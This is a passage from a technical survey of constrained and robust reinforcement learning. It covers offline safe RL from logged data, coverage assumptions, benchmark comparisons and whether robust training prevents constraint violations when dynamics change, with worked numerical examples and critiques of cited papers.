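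| RNPG with ξ unknown, Ganguly and colleagues | accurate worst-case evaluation | ε⁻⁴ | violation of up to ε; cannot be efficient in general unless P = NP |

### When a primal-dual method converges anyway

Ma and colleagues note that a duality gap doesn't rule out global convergence for a primal-dual algorithm. A gap means that no Lagrange multiplier makes the best safe policy a maximum of the Lagrangian, but a gradient method can also settle at a stationary point that isn't a maximum.

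On the machine with separate worst cases, the robust plan is a stationary point at λ = 2.43. The gradient with respect to x is zero there, and the plan meets the limit exactly, so λ doesn't change either. It is also the only stationary point with λ between 0 and 36, the range Wang and colleagues allow. Their theorem guarantees that at least one iterate comes close to a stationary point, so on this machine that iterate is close to the robust plan despite the gap.

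Whether the algorithm stays at the robust plan depends on its step sizes. At λ = 2.43 the plan minimises the Lagrangian over x, while the policy update tries to maximise it, so after a small move in either direction the update pushes x further the same way. Without damping, x and λ spiral away from the plan. The damping term that Wang and colleagues use to pull λ towards zero can prevent this if λ reacts much faster than the policy. With small steps and a damping coefficient of 0.001, the step size for λ has to be at least about 220 times the step size for x. An algorithm that starts near the robust plan then settles where service is about 0.0024 below the limit, a shortfall that a safety margin of the same size would cover. A fast, damped multiplier works because it rises when service falls short and drops to zero when there is a surplus, much like a rectified penalty.

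Larger problems can have many stationary points, most of which may be poor policies. The hardness result also applies to primal-dual methods, so if one succeeds on a larger problem, it is because of that problem's structure or a good starting point.

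## Whether logged data can establish that a constraint holds

An offline learner can't try an action to see what happens, so it has to evaluate policies partly on actions that its log rarely or never contains. The errors in these evaluations don't average out, because optimization favors policies with low estimated costs, and an estimate can be low either because the true costs are low or because the logged data understate them.

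### Ten trips without a collision

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to collide on at most 5% of its trips. Its log contains 300 trips on the main road, six of which had a collision, and ten trips on a faster shortcut, none of which did. The observed collision rates are 2% and 0%, so a planner that treats them as the true rates sends every trip through the shortcut.

If the shortcut's true collision rate is p, ten trips pass without a collision with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability falls to 5% at

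p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26,

so the ten clean trips leave a 95% upper bound of about 26%. The corresponding bound for the main road is 3.9%. A pessimistic learner plans with the upper bounds instead of the averages. It may use the shortcut on about 5% of trips and no more, since 0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 3.9% is 5%.

The shortcut may be the safer road, but it would take 59 trips without a violation to bring the upper bound on its risk below 5%. The log has only 10, and an offline learner can't collect the other 49, though an online learner with a shrinking safety margin could.

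The averages are even less reliable when the planner has more options. Suppose there are 20 shortcuts, each with ten logged trips and a true collision rate of 10%. Each shortcut has a 35% chance of showing no collisions in its log, so at least one almost certainly will, and a planner that minimizes the average will pick such a shortcut. For 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold, each may fail only 0.25% of the time. For a shortcut with no logged collisions, this raises the upper bound on the collision rate from 26% to 45%.

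In problems with many steps, the learner usually relies on a critic, a neural network that estimates the total cost still to come after each action. The critic also estimates costs for actions that are missing from the log, where there is no data to correct it. If an estimate is too low, the policy moves towards that action, and the Bellman updates carry the error back to earlier states. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that in Lagrangian methods, a biased cost estimate moves the multiplier the wrong way, which makes the policy either unsafe or too cautious.

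### Full and partial coverage

Theorists measure how well a log represents a policy by comparing two sets of frequencies. Let D(s, a) be the share of records with state s and action a, and scale the policy's occupancy measure μ so that it adds up to 1. The ratio

w(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s, a) / D(s, a)

is the importance weight of that pair. The largest weight, often written C, is the policy's coverage coefficient. Averaging w times cost over the log estimates the policy's cost without running it.

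Suppose 10% of the records in the machine's log are service attempts and 2.5% are steps in service. Under the nominal model, the plan x = 4/17 spends 22% of its discounted steps on attempts and 5.6% in service, so C is about 2.2. A plan that attempts service at every working step spends 80% on attempts and 20% in service, so its C is 8. If the log contained no attempts, C would be infinite for every plan that services the machine.

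When the coefficient C is large, a few records account for most of the estimate. With costs between 0 and 1 per step, 1,000 records and correct weights, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin on the average cost per step of 0.09 if C is 2.2 and 0.31 if C is 8.

Full coverage requires C to be bounded for every policy, while partial coverage requires this only for an optimal policy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues point out in *Safe and Efficient* (2024) that the difference matters more for safety than for ordinary offline learning, because a log with full coverage has to include every dangerous action in every dangerous state. Collecting such a log would require taking the actions the constraint is meant to prevent.

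Hong and Tewari (2025) explain in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* that earlier primal-dual methods needed full coverage because they had to estimate whether the current policy broke the limit before raising or lowering the multiplier λ. The log therefore had to cover every policy the algorithm passed through on the way to its answer.

Partial coverage is much easier to satisfy but just as hard to verify. Whether it holds depends on which policy is optimal and where that policy leads in the true environment, and an operator with only a log knows neither. Hong and Tewari's analysis also assumes a known upper bound on C.

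### Solving the linear program from a log

Zhang and colleagues return to the linear program over occupancy measures instead of evaluating a series of policies. They make the weights w the unknowns and consider only weights up to a bound B, so the algorithm can't choose a plan that depends heavily on state-action pairs the log barely contains.

The objective, the cost and the flow constraints are all estimated as averages over the log. Because these averages contain sampling error, the true optimum may not satisfy the estimated constraints exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore loosen the flow constraints by ζ and the cost limit by κ, both of which shrink as 1/√n as the number of records n grows. Their algorithm, POCC, takes primal-dual steps on the loosened problem and averages the weights across steps. The method also handles objectives that are convex in the occupancy measure, such as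 imitating an expert while spending little time in unsafe states.

Loosening the limit is the opposite of adding a safety margin. It keeps the best safe policy in the running, but it also lets in policies that are slightly unsafe. The theorem accordingly bounds the violation rather than ruling it out. Apart from a term that shrinks with the number of iterations, the bound on the violation is

6 L B √(2 ln(2|W||X|/δ)) / ((1 − γ)√n),

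where L measures how sharply the cost changes with the occupancy measure, and |W| and |X| are the sizes of two function classes that the algorithm searches. A designer who wants no violation could tighten the limit by this amount, provided that the log also covers the best policy for the tighter limit.

For the machine, with L = 1, B = 2.2, 100 functions in each class and 95% confidence overall, the bound needs about seven million logged records to exclude a plan with no service at all. The sixteen logged attempts were enough for a safe plan earlier because the operator knew that only one probability was uncertain.

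Two details limit the method in practice. The published flow constraints use the true transition probabilities, but the records as defined don't include the next state. A working version has to estimate these probabilities from logged next states, which adds another source of error. The method also needs the probability that the logged decision-maker would choose each action, because it finds a set of weights and recovers the policy by multiplying each weight by that probability, then rescaling. A company that logged its own software may know these action probabilities, but they are rarely available for human drivers or doctors.

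Hong and Tewari remove the second requirement with a technique called Lagrangian decomposition. They introduce two copies of the occupancy measure, μ and ν, and require them to be equal. They then write ν as

ν(s, a) = π(a|s) × (chance of starting in s + discounted flow into s under μ),

with the starting chance scaled by 1 − γ. The policy π now appears in the problem as an unknown, so the algorithm finds it directly and nobody needs to know how the log came about.

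In exchange, the algorithm's class of value functions has to contain the true action-value function of every policy. Without this assumption, the policy at a saddle point of the Lagrangian, where neither player can improve, may not be optimal. Earlier work removed these suboptimal saddle points by adding a regularization term, and one method needed about 1/ε⁴ records to come within ε of the optimum. Hong and Tewari's method needs about C² / ((1 − γ)²ε²), so halving the permitted error takes four times as much data. Raising C from 2.2 to 8 takes about 13 times as much. The best known lower bound is C / ((1 − γ)ε²). With C = 10 and γ = 0.99, their method needs 1,000 times this bound, so a better method may exist.

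### Sampling error and a changed environment

Pessimism protects against having too little data about the environment that produced the log. If that environment changes, even a large log can be inaccurate about the new conditions.

Suppose the machine's operator has 1,600 logged attempts, half of them successful. The 95% interval for u now starts at 0.475, and a pessimistic plan attempts service on 25% of working steps. If wear later reduces u to 0.3, this plan delivers service of 0.072, below the required 0.111. The pessimistic plan based on sixteen attempts would still have met the requirement, because its interval started at 0.247 and it therefore attempted service on 48% of working steps. That interval was wide enough to cover the wear only by accident, and the operator lost this protection when more data narrowed it.

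The operator has to allow for each problem separately to guard against both. Subtracting an allowance of 0.2 for wear from the lower confidence limit of 0.475 gives 0.275. The plan for that value attempts service on 43% of working steps and delivers 0.121 at u = 0.3. It earns about 0.08 less than the purely pessimistic plan if the machine never wears.

More data would shrink the allowance for sampling error but not the one for wear. (An opponent who adapts to the new policy is another source of change, and a later section covers it.)

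### CROP-VI and coverage under the worst model

*Robust Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) presents CROP-VI, an algorithm that uses logged data to look for a policy that satisfies the constraint under every transition model within a total-variation ball.

To cope with large state spaces, the analysis assumes that transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, so records of one situation can be used to estimate probabilities in others. Suppose the probability that a truck skids is a linear function of its load, and the log gives estimates at 20% and 60% of full load, each with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The prediction at 40% load has a standard error of 1.4 points, even though no truck carried that load. At full load it is 4.5 points. Coverage here means that the logged features vary in the directions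 the policy will use. If every logged truck carried the same load, the effect of load could not be estimated, however many records there were.

CROP-VI lowers its reward estimates to prevent over-estimation. It handles the limit with a rectified Lagrangian, which, like the rectified penalty described earlier, does not reward surplus safety. It also applies "asymmetric optimism" to the constraint to balance exploration and exploitation, which is puzzling because an offline learner can't explore. The optimism may stop sampling error from excluding the best safe policy, as κ does in POCC. But it can also admit policies that only look safe, so it needs good data.

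The paper proves that the learned policy is feasible under the worst-case model and has a near-optimal worst-case return, under data-coverage assumptions that it calls mild. It gives bounds for partial and full feature coverage, and shows that performance degrades gracefully if the features are only approximately right.

Partial coverage is a strong assumption for a robust constraint, because the constraint depends on the costs of states that the policy reaches under the worst model, and the log comes from a different model. Suppose a truck skids on 0.1% of logged steps but would skid on 5.1% under the worst model in the uncertainty set. A log of 2,000 steps contains about two skids. If neither led to a collision, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a collision after a skid is still 78%.

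| | Chance of a skid per step | Bound on collisions from skids per step |
|---|---|---|
| Logged environment | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Worst model in the set | 5.1% | 4.0% |

Those two records have little effect on the ordinary constraint but could determine whether the robust one holds. Lowering the robust bound below 1% would require 14 skids without a collision, or about 14,000 logged steps.

A total-variation ball can also include distributions that put probability on states that never appear in the log. Unless the features connect such a state to recorded ones, a pessimistic learner has to assume the highest possible cost there. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the logged frequencies would exclude such states.

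### How practical methods stay close to the data

Neural networks satisfy few of the assumptions in these theorems. Practical methods instead keep the policy near actions in the log, and differ mainly in how they do it.

Two methods from 2022 serve as standard baselines. CPQ, by Xu, Zhan and Zhu, trains its cost critic to overestimate the cost of actions outside the data, then updates the reward values using only actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the critic overestimates too much, few actions qualify. COptiDICE, by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, estimates the ratio between a policy's stationary distribution and that of the data, the same kind of weight that Zhang and colleagues use. It then imitates the logged actions in proportion to their weights.

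*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which trains a conditional variational autoencoder. This pair of networks compresses each logged action into a short code and reconstructs the action from the code and the state. Training gives more weight to actions whose estimated cost is lower than usual for their state, so the most probable codes decode into typical low-cost actions. Another encoder then searches that region for codes that earn high reward. Neither of the two training objectives includes the cost limit, so the policy's caution depends on how tightly the designer restricts the codes.

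LSPC weights actions by exponentials of their estimated advantages, which magnifies the critic's errors. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the errors are Gaussian with no bias and a standard deviation of 1, measured in units of the method's temperature setting, the variance of an update is 4.7 times the square of the correct update. At a standard deviation of 2, the factor is about 2,900. Implementations cap the weights to prevent this, but then all actions whose weights exceed the cap count equally.

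**Diffusion regularization.** A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise in small steps. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model to imitate the logged behavior, and trains a simpler, faster policy with a penalty for departing from it. When the reward and cost gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each before averaging them.

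Staying near the data is safe only if the data are safe. Guo and colleagues bound the policy's cost by the cost of the logged behavior plus a term of at least

c_max √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the highest cost of one step and ε limits the Kullback-Leibler distance between the two policies. With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the added term is about 1,414, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. They conclude that the policy is guaranteed to be at least as safe as the logged behavior, but the bound implies this only if the two policies are identical.

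Reachability methods first work out which states are still recoverable, without reference to reward. FISOR, a 2024 method, learns for each state the worst violation that even the best policy could not avoid. It maximizes reward where that policy avoids all violations and minimizes future violations elsewhere. FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, uses the same division but replaces FISOR's exponential weights with the critic's gradient. At each step it generates 16 candidate actions, filters them with a hazard critic, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.

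A CMDP permits some cost, so a rule against any violation is stricter than necessary. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) lets the safe set depend on the remaining budget δ. An action is available only if the lowest expected future cost after taking it is at most δ. After a step with cost c, the budget becomes (δ − c)/γ. For example, with γ = 0.9, a budget of 10 is still 10 after a step that costs 1.

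This accounting works in a deterministic environment but fails in a random one. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 1 and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest possible future cost is 2 or a state where the future cost is 0. The expected cost can be as low as 1, so the action is available. In the first state, the remaining budget of 1 is too small for any action to be available, while in the second the whole budget goes unused. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity in random environments, using a framework in which the new budget can depend on the next state. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solves the same problem by giving each possible next state its own budget.

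The budget method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and one trained agent can work with any budget. However, the method's safe set depends on the lowest future cost, which the learner estimates by favoring the logged actions that appear to have the lowest cost. If the log understates a cost, the safe set will be too large.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a benchmark with logs from simulated robots and cars. They train a policy on a log, run it in the simulator and divide its average cost per episode by the cost limit. A score of at most 1 counts as safe. Because the same simulator produced the log, the benchmark tests how well a method works with limited data, not how well it works in a changed environment.

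Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 tasks, with cost limits of 5 or 10. Hu and colleagues compared nine methods on 38 tasks, all with a limit of 10. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the limit.

| Method | Keswani and colleagues, 26 tasks | Hu and colleagues, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the whole log | 26 | not tested |
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | not tested | 1 |
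| BCQ-Lag (value learning with a multiplier) | 25 | 23 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 24 |
| CDT (sequence model given target reward and cost) | 16 | 15 |
| CPQ | 14 | 11 |
| LSPC | 11 | not tested |
| FISOR | 0 | 5 |
| FOCAL | 0 | not tested |
| QPT | not tested | 0 |

Hu and colleagues' QPT extends CDT by using reward and cost critics to train the sequence model and to choose among its candidate actions.

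The simplest safe method, imitating only the trajectories that met the limit, broke one limit in 38, fewer than any other baseline. Its average normalized reward on the driving tasks was 0.36, against 0.71 for QPT, but in the robot suites it was only 0.04 to 0.06 lower than QPT's.

A low cost can also mean that a policy does very little. On the driving tasks, CPQ's average cost was 0.24 of the limit in one comparison and 0.10 in the other, but its normalized reward was about −0.05, which means it earned less than the worst trajectory in the log.

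The two comparisons disagree about the baselines, sometimes widely. On the nine driving tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that BCQ-Lag broke every limit, with an average cost of 7.48 times the limit. Hu and colleagues found it safe on all nine, with an average of 0.64 times the limit. Hu and colleagues set the limit twice as high, but that explains only a factor of two in the difference. Other entries are identical to two decimal places, such as BCQ-Lag's cost of 57.06 on HalfCheetah and COptiDICE's 23.64 on Swimmer, so the tables are not independent evidence.

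How Hu and colleagues chose configurations may explain part of the disagreement. For each method, they reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that tested as safe, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. Choosing this way requires running each candidate policy in the simulator. An operator who has only a log can't do that, and running unsafe candidates on real equipment would defeat the purpose of learning offline.

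This kind of selection also makes the reported costs too low, for the same reason that the planner chose a shortcut whose record was good by chance. QPT's cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 of the limit on 13 of the 38 tasks. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes and three random seeds, so the true cost of some of those policies may be over the limit.

FOCAL is a fairer test, because Keswani and colleagues used the same hyperparameters on every task. Even so, they chose the number of candidate actions after trying four values on five of the benchmark's tasks. All four values were safe there, so the choice mainly affected reward. Safety did depend on how widely FOCAL samples its candidates, which is controlled by another setting. On one navigation task, three fixed values of that setting gave costs of 1.36 to 1.63 times the limit, while the rule that adjusts the value to each state gave 0.80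 times the limit. An operator who picked one of those fixed values could not have told from a log that it was unsafe.

FOCAL's average costs are all within the limit, but they are also averages over three training runs, and an operator would deploy only one of the trained policies. On the CarGoal2 task, the mean cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if one of them is about 1.9, so one of the three policies had a cost of nearly twice the limit. By the same calculation, at least one run exceeded the limit on each of four other tasks.

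Keswani and colleagues also checked the hazard critic directly. On three tasks, the critic had classified the action as feasible in between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. They state that FOCAL doesn't guarantee safety in every state.

When trained on a quarter of the logged trajectories, FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks tested and usually earned somewhat less reward. In a harder test, it trained on only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, which removed most records of what goes wrong near the limit. The resulting policies had no measured cost on any of three tasks. Reward barely changed on HalfCheetah, but fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper. The retained trajectories still included some violations, because fewer than 3% of the original trajectories had none, which was too few to train on.

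## Whether robust training prevents violations when the dynamics change

The DSRL benchmark leaves the dynamics unchanged. In other tests, researchers train a policy under one set of dynamics, freeze it, change the dynamics and measure how often or how far the policy exceeds its limit. Robust training usually made violations rarer or smaller in these tests, but did not eliminate them.

### How often the limits broke

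*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of whether robust training prevents violations when the dynamics change. Its method adds random noise of about ten different sizes to each state during training and evaluates the critic on every noisy copy. It then combines the results using learned weights that are supposed to favor low rewards and high costs. Designers can add the method to an existing constrained algorithm.

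The main tests used a quadrotor and a cart with a pole, each of which had to hold a position or follow a path. The pole had to stay nearly upright and the quadrotor within a band of heights. At test time, random noise altered the length and mass of the pole, or the mass and inertia of the quadrotor. PPO-Lagrangian, CUP and CPPO are constrained algorithms that do not account for changed dynamics, and RAMU is a rival robust method. The table gives the share of violations, with reward in parentheses, before and after adding Fuz-RL. Each figure is an average over ten seeds and ten episodes.

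| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | CPPO | RAMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, hold | 0.27 (87) → 0.22 (93) | 0.30 (50) → 0.25 (74) | 0.31 (77) → 0.28 (82) | 0.20 (86) |
| Cart, follow | 0.21 (91) → 0.22 (112) | 0.18 (77) → 0.14 (100) | 0.32 (106) → 0.23 (107) | 0.14 (79) |
| Quadrotor, hold | 0.28 (142) → 0.13 (156) | 0.14 (117) → 0.14 (139) | 0.17 (117) → 0.09 (130) | 0.17 (120) |
| Quadrotor, follow | 0.58 (203) → 0.38 (194) | 0.12 (152) → 0.12 (168) | 0.73 (124) → 0.59 (151) | 0.31 (123) |

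Across the twelve pairs, the average share of violations fell from 0.30 to 0.23. Most of the differences are smaller than the published standard deviations of around 0.1. RAMU had fewer violations than the Fuz-RL version in seven of the twelve comparisons, but it earned less reward in ten of them. In a simulated power grid where the generators' inertia and damping drifted by up to 10%, adding Fuz-RL to PPO-Lagrangian reduced the share of violations only from 0.52 to 0.47.

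Sun and colleagues report a clearer success for RCPO, though they plot their results without giving violation rates. They ran three small problems five times each. In a gambling problem and in Frozen-Lake, a grid world with slippery ice, RCPO satisfied the constraint, while PCPO, a constrained method that ignores model error, violated it. In the gambling problem, RCPO's reward was close to that of a robust method with no constraint, so the constraint reduced reward only slightly. The third problem, N-chain, does not test safety because even the unconstrained method satisfied the constraint. In Point Gather, a simulated robot task with Gaussian noise added at test time, RCPO satisfied the constraint and received much more reward than two non-robust constrained methods.

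Bossens's results are more mixed. He trained each algorithm 20 times and ran every trained policy 50 times in each test setting. One task is to restock a warehouse without exceeding a purchasing limit, and the tests vary the mean and spread of demand. The other two are five-by-five grid worlds where the agent must reach a goal while limiting its visits to costly cells. He used a score from Mankowitz and colleagues' 2020 work on simulated control, which subtracts a penalty for excess cost from the reward. In his settings, the penalty is 500 for each unit of cost above the limit.

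| Test | Learned adversary | Robust Lagrangian | Worst model for reward | Worst model for cost | Constrained, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, nine demand distributions | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1, different chance that a move succeeds | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 1, some moves displaced | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
| Grid 2, different chance that a move succeeds | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
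| Grid 2, failed moves go to a harmful cell | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

The robust variant with a learned adversary beat the non-robust baseline in every test. But if the published error figures are standard errors, its lead is about two standard errors on the first grid and one or less everywhere else. The robust Lagrangian's warehouse result is more convincing, with a lead of about three standard errors on the same assumption. On the first grid, the baseline beat all three robust variants that lacked a learned adversary.

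Bossens tested every policy greedily, by always taking its most probable action. This can greatly change how a constrained policy behaves, because the best constrained policy often has to randomize. The machine's robust plan attempts service with probability 8/17, so its greedy version never attempts service and breaks the limit under every model. Some of the violations in the table may come from this greedy testing.

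### Changes inside and outside the training range

Testing a policy under dynamics inside the uncertainty set checks whether the algorithm found a robust policy. The guarantee doesn't cover dynamics outside the set, so tests there check whether the policy still prevents violations without it.

The gambling and Frozen-Lake results appear to be of the first kind, since Sun and colleagues describe RCPO as meeting the worst-case constraint over a Kullback-Leibler set. It is unclear how the Gaussian noise in Point Gather relates to any set.

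In the experiments by Bossens, whether a change falls inside the set depends on how much data he collected. A random policy gathers the data. With 25 cells, four actions and 90% confidence, the radius of his L1 ball after n visits to a state and action is

α = √(48.5 / n).

If a move that used to succeed with probability 0.8 now succeeds with probability 0.5, the L1 distance between the old and new distributions is 0.6. The set then contains the new distribution only if n is at most 134. Collecting more data removes the protection against a change in the dynamics, as it did with the machine's wear.

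Every method exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin in the harshest test, where moves on the second grid succeed half the time and failures send the agent to a harmful cell. Other scores suggest that each step reduces the reward by 1. If so, the steps in a 100-step run can reduce it by at most 100, and even the best score of −1,259 implies an average excess cost of at least 2.3. The limit for the whole run is only about 0.6.

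The test conditions for Fuz-RL are hard to compare with its training conditions. The training noise applies to the state, whereas the dynamics tests change physical quantities such as the length of the pole. Wan and colleagues also give two different ranges for the test noise, up to 1 in the main text and up to 0.1 in an appendix. The training noise on the cart tasks ranged from 0.1 to 1, so the largest test noise could have matched the largest training noise or been only a tenth of it.

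Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about larger changes, although most of it comes from tasks without a cost limit. They trained policies with 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms from their library, RobustRLlib, then tested them without further training under the same 220 changes, grouped into four levels of severity. They used five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On the walking and running tasks, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. DR-SAC, one of the strongest methods for changed dynamics, had trained on the walking and running tasks with multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1, so only the mildest tests were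 within its training range.

Part of that lead comes from better underlying algorithms. Methods that vary the environment during training scored 9.6 points above the average standard method, but only 6.6 above the algorithms they were built on. Methods that learn from fixed data scored between 0.1 points below and 3.8 points above their underlying algorithms.

RobustRLlib has one test with an explicit cost budget, in which a simulated robot arm must open a drawer without straining its joint limits too much. Each of the 14 test conditions moves one quantity outside the reference training range. For example, the cabinet's mass varies by up to 20% in training and by 40% in the test, and the delay before an action takes effect rises from at most two steps to three or four. Chen and colleagues used three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

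SPiDR-PPO, a robust safe method, opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes and stayed within the cost budget in 84%. DR-PPO, which trains on randomized dynamics without a budget, opened the drawer just as reliably but never stayed within the budget. SPiDR-PPO still exceeded the budget in about 860 of 5,376 episodes, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that robust safe methods can "ensure" constraint satisfaction under shifts is too strong. Some of these violations may be compatible with SPiDR-PPO's training constraint, which limits only the average cost.

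### Robustness or a stricter limit

The drawer result doesn't show that robustness made SPiDR-PPO safer. Of the five methods tested, only SPiDR-PPO and RAMU-PPO were trained with a cost budget, so DR-PPO was not trained to stay within one. The comparison shows that randomizing the dynamics alone does not make a policy safe. To isolate the effect of robustness, Chen and colleagues would have needed a method trained with the same budget and randomized dynamics, but without SPiDR's penalty for uncertain predictions.

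Even that comparison would not rule out the possibility that a robust policy is safer simply because it is more cautious. If so, an ordinary constrained algorithm with a stricter limit would do as well. In the original machine example, tightening the limit by the right margin produces exactly the robust plan. The two approaches give different plans only when some actions are more uncertain than others, as in the example with a second contractor.

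A fair test would compare the rewards of the two methods at equal levels of safety. It would train the non-robust baseline with several safety margins and use the one at which, under changed dynamics, the baseline breaks the original limit as often as the robust policy does. None of the comparisons above does this, because their baselines have either the same limit as the robust method or no limit at all.

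The Fuz-RL results give some indirect evidence that robust training does more than make a policy cautious. A stricter limit usually lowers reward, but Fuz-RL raised it in 11 of the 12 comparisons under changed dynamics. However, reward in these tasks depends mainly on staying close to a target, so a policy that controls the pole or quadrotor more steadily will generally be both safer and better rewarded. The tasks therefore reveal little about the trade-off between safety and reward that a matched test would examine.

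The choice of underlying algorithm mattered more than robust training. When the quadrotor followed a path, the share of violations was 0.12 for ordinary CUP and 0.73 for ordinary CPPO, while the largest reduction from adding Fuz-RL was 0.20. Ordinary CUP also had fewer violations and a higher reward than RAMU, a robust method.

There is a further problem with crediting Fuz-RL's gains to worst-case planning. The method has an interaction parameter η, which has to be positive for the combined value to be pessimistic. With two noise levels and weights g₁ and g₂, Wan and colleagues choose η to satisfy

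(1 + ηg₁)(1 + ηg₂) = 1 + η.

According to the paper, the weights also pass through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. The equation then reduces to η²g₁g₂ = 0, so η has to be zero. The same happens with ten levels, and the method becomes an ordinary weighted average over noisy states. The network learns the weights by matching observed returns, and this objective doesn't specifically favor bad outcomes. An appendix refers instead to a sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, so the code may differ from the description. If the description is right, the gains probably come from smoothing the critic's estimates.

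### What a larger set costs

A larger uncertainty set can only lower the best guaranteed reward, but the experiments show little about how fast it falls. As an example, the table lists the machine's best robust plan for different radii around the nominal success probability of 0.5, and the reward that plan earns if the nominal value is correct.

| Radius | Lowest success probability | Attempt rate | Reward if u = 0.5 |
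|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.889 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.863 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.821 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.744 |
| 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.606 |
| 0.39 or more | 0.11 or less | none | none |

The first 0.10 of the uncertainty set's radius lowers reward by 0.026, and the last 0.08 lowers it by 0.138. At a slightly larger radius, no plan is safe. A designer who tests only one radius can't tell whether reward is still falling slowly there or the problem is close to infeasible.

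Wan and colleagues came closest to such a sweep in these experiments when they varied the number of noise levels. Each added level is noisier than the last, so adding levels also widens the range. The policy was often unsafe with one level, performed best with 5 to 15, and earned less reward with 25. They attribute the drop at 25 partly to harder training, so it doesn't measure only the reward lost to caution.

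Too much caution can also make a policy useless. In the first test on the first grid, the variant that plans for the worst cost scored −200 in every training run. Its policies stayed within the limit for all 200 steps but never reached the goal. Bossens suggests that they learned to avoid the costly cells without learning to approach the goal. This failure may be due as much to training as to robustness, because the variant with a learned adversary did find safe routes to the goal.

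Defenders of robust training reply that the worst-case criterion causes over-caution and that a milder criterion can avoid it. Wan and colleagues compared Fuz-RL with a strict worst-case method on a simple task with limits on position and velocity. The worst-case method stayed within only 23.6% of the permitted states. Fuz-RL earned 2.17 times as much reward and was safe 97% of the time, while a non-robust method violated the boundary 32.6% of the time.

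Caution sacrifices an unusually large amount of reward in that task. Both position and velocity have to stay between −2 and 2, and two of the four reward peaks lie just outside those limits. The highest permitted rewards are therefore at the corners of the allowed region, where a step gives a reward of 4.76, compared with 4 at the best points well inside it. The result shows that worst-case planning can give up a lot of reward, but doesn't establish that it usually does.

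Wan and colleagues also claim to have proved that their problem is equivalent to the robust CMDP. If it were, the best policies for the two problems would be equally cautious, and a milder criterion could not explain Fuz-RL's advantage. The proof assumes that the learned weights always account for the worst model in the set, but the training procedure does not guarantee this. The extra reward is easier to explain if Fuz-RL solves a different problem that allows some violations.

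A quantile criterion, such as a chance constraint over the possible models, makes that tolerance explicit. Suppose the machine's operator treats u as normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.125. Planning for u = 0.25 leaves about a 2% chance of breaking the limit and lowers the reward by 0.10 if the nominal value is right. Accepting a 20% chance means planning for u = 0.395, which lowers the reward by only 0.03. Whether the extra reward justifies the higher risk depends on what a violation does to the machine and on whether the assumed probabilities are right.

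### Small simulations and scripted changes

The constrained tests above cover a small range of conditions. They include a warehouse, two grids of 25 cells, a pole on a cart and one robot arm, all simulated. The researchers also chose the changes beforehand, usually as random noise or a fixed multiplier on a physical quantity, and no adversary searches for the policy's weak points. Chen and colleagues criticize earlier work for testing each method in its own environments under its own shifts, which makes the results hard to compare. RobustRLlib largely fixes this for reward, but has only one task with a cost budget.

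Real systems also tend to change in several ways at once. In two RobustRLlib tasks that have no budget, Chen and colleagues combined changes in the dynamics with delays, noise and other disturbances, and even the strongest robust algorithms lost more than half their normal score. The drawer tests move only one quantity at a time outside its training range, so they don't show whether SPiDR-PPO would stay within its budget if the drawer became stiffer and the arm became slower to respond at the same time.

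## Whether a fixed uncertainty set can represent a strategic adversary

None of the tests in the previous section included an opponent who searched for a policy's weak points. Ganguly and colleagues argue that robust CMDPs could not handle one. They say existing methods address passive uncertainty, such as the gap between a simulator and the real system, whereas another agent may change its behavior in response to the policy. In their view, this makes fixed ambiguity sets (their term for uncertainty sets) "fundamentally inadequate".

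The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the worst-case model can change with the policy even though the set is fixed. A robust CMDP evaluates each policy under the model in the set that is worst for that policy. This is equivalent to facing an adversary who chooses a model after seeing the policy.

### Opponents who choose a model at every step

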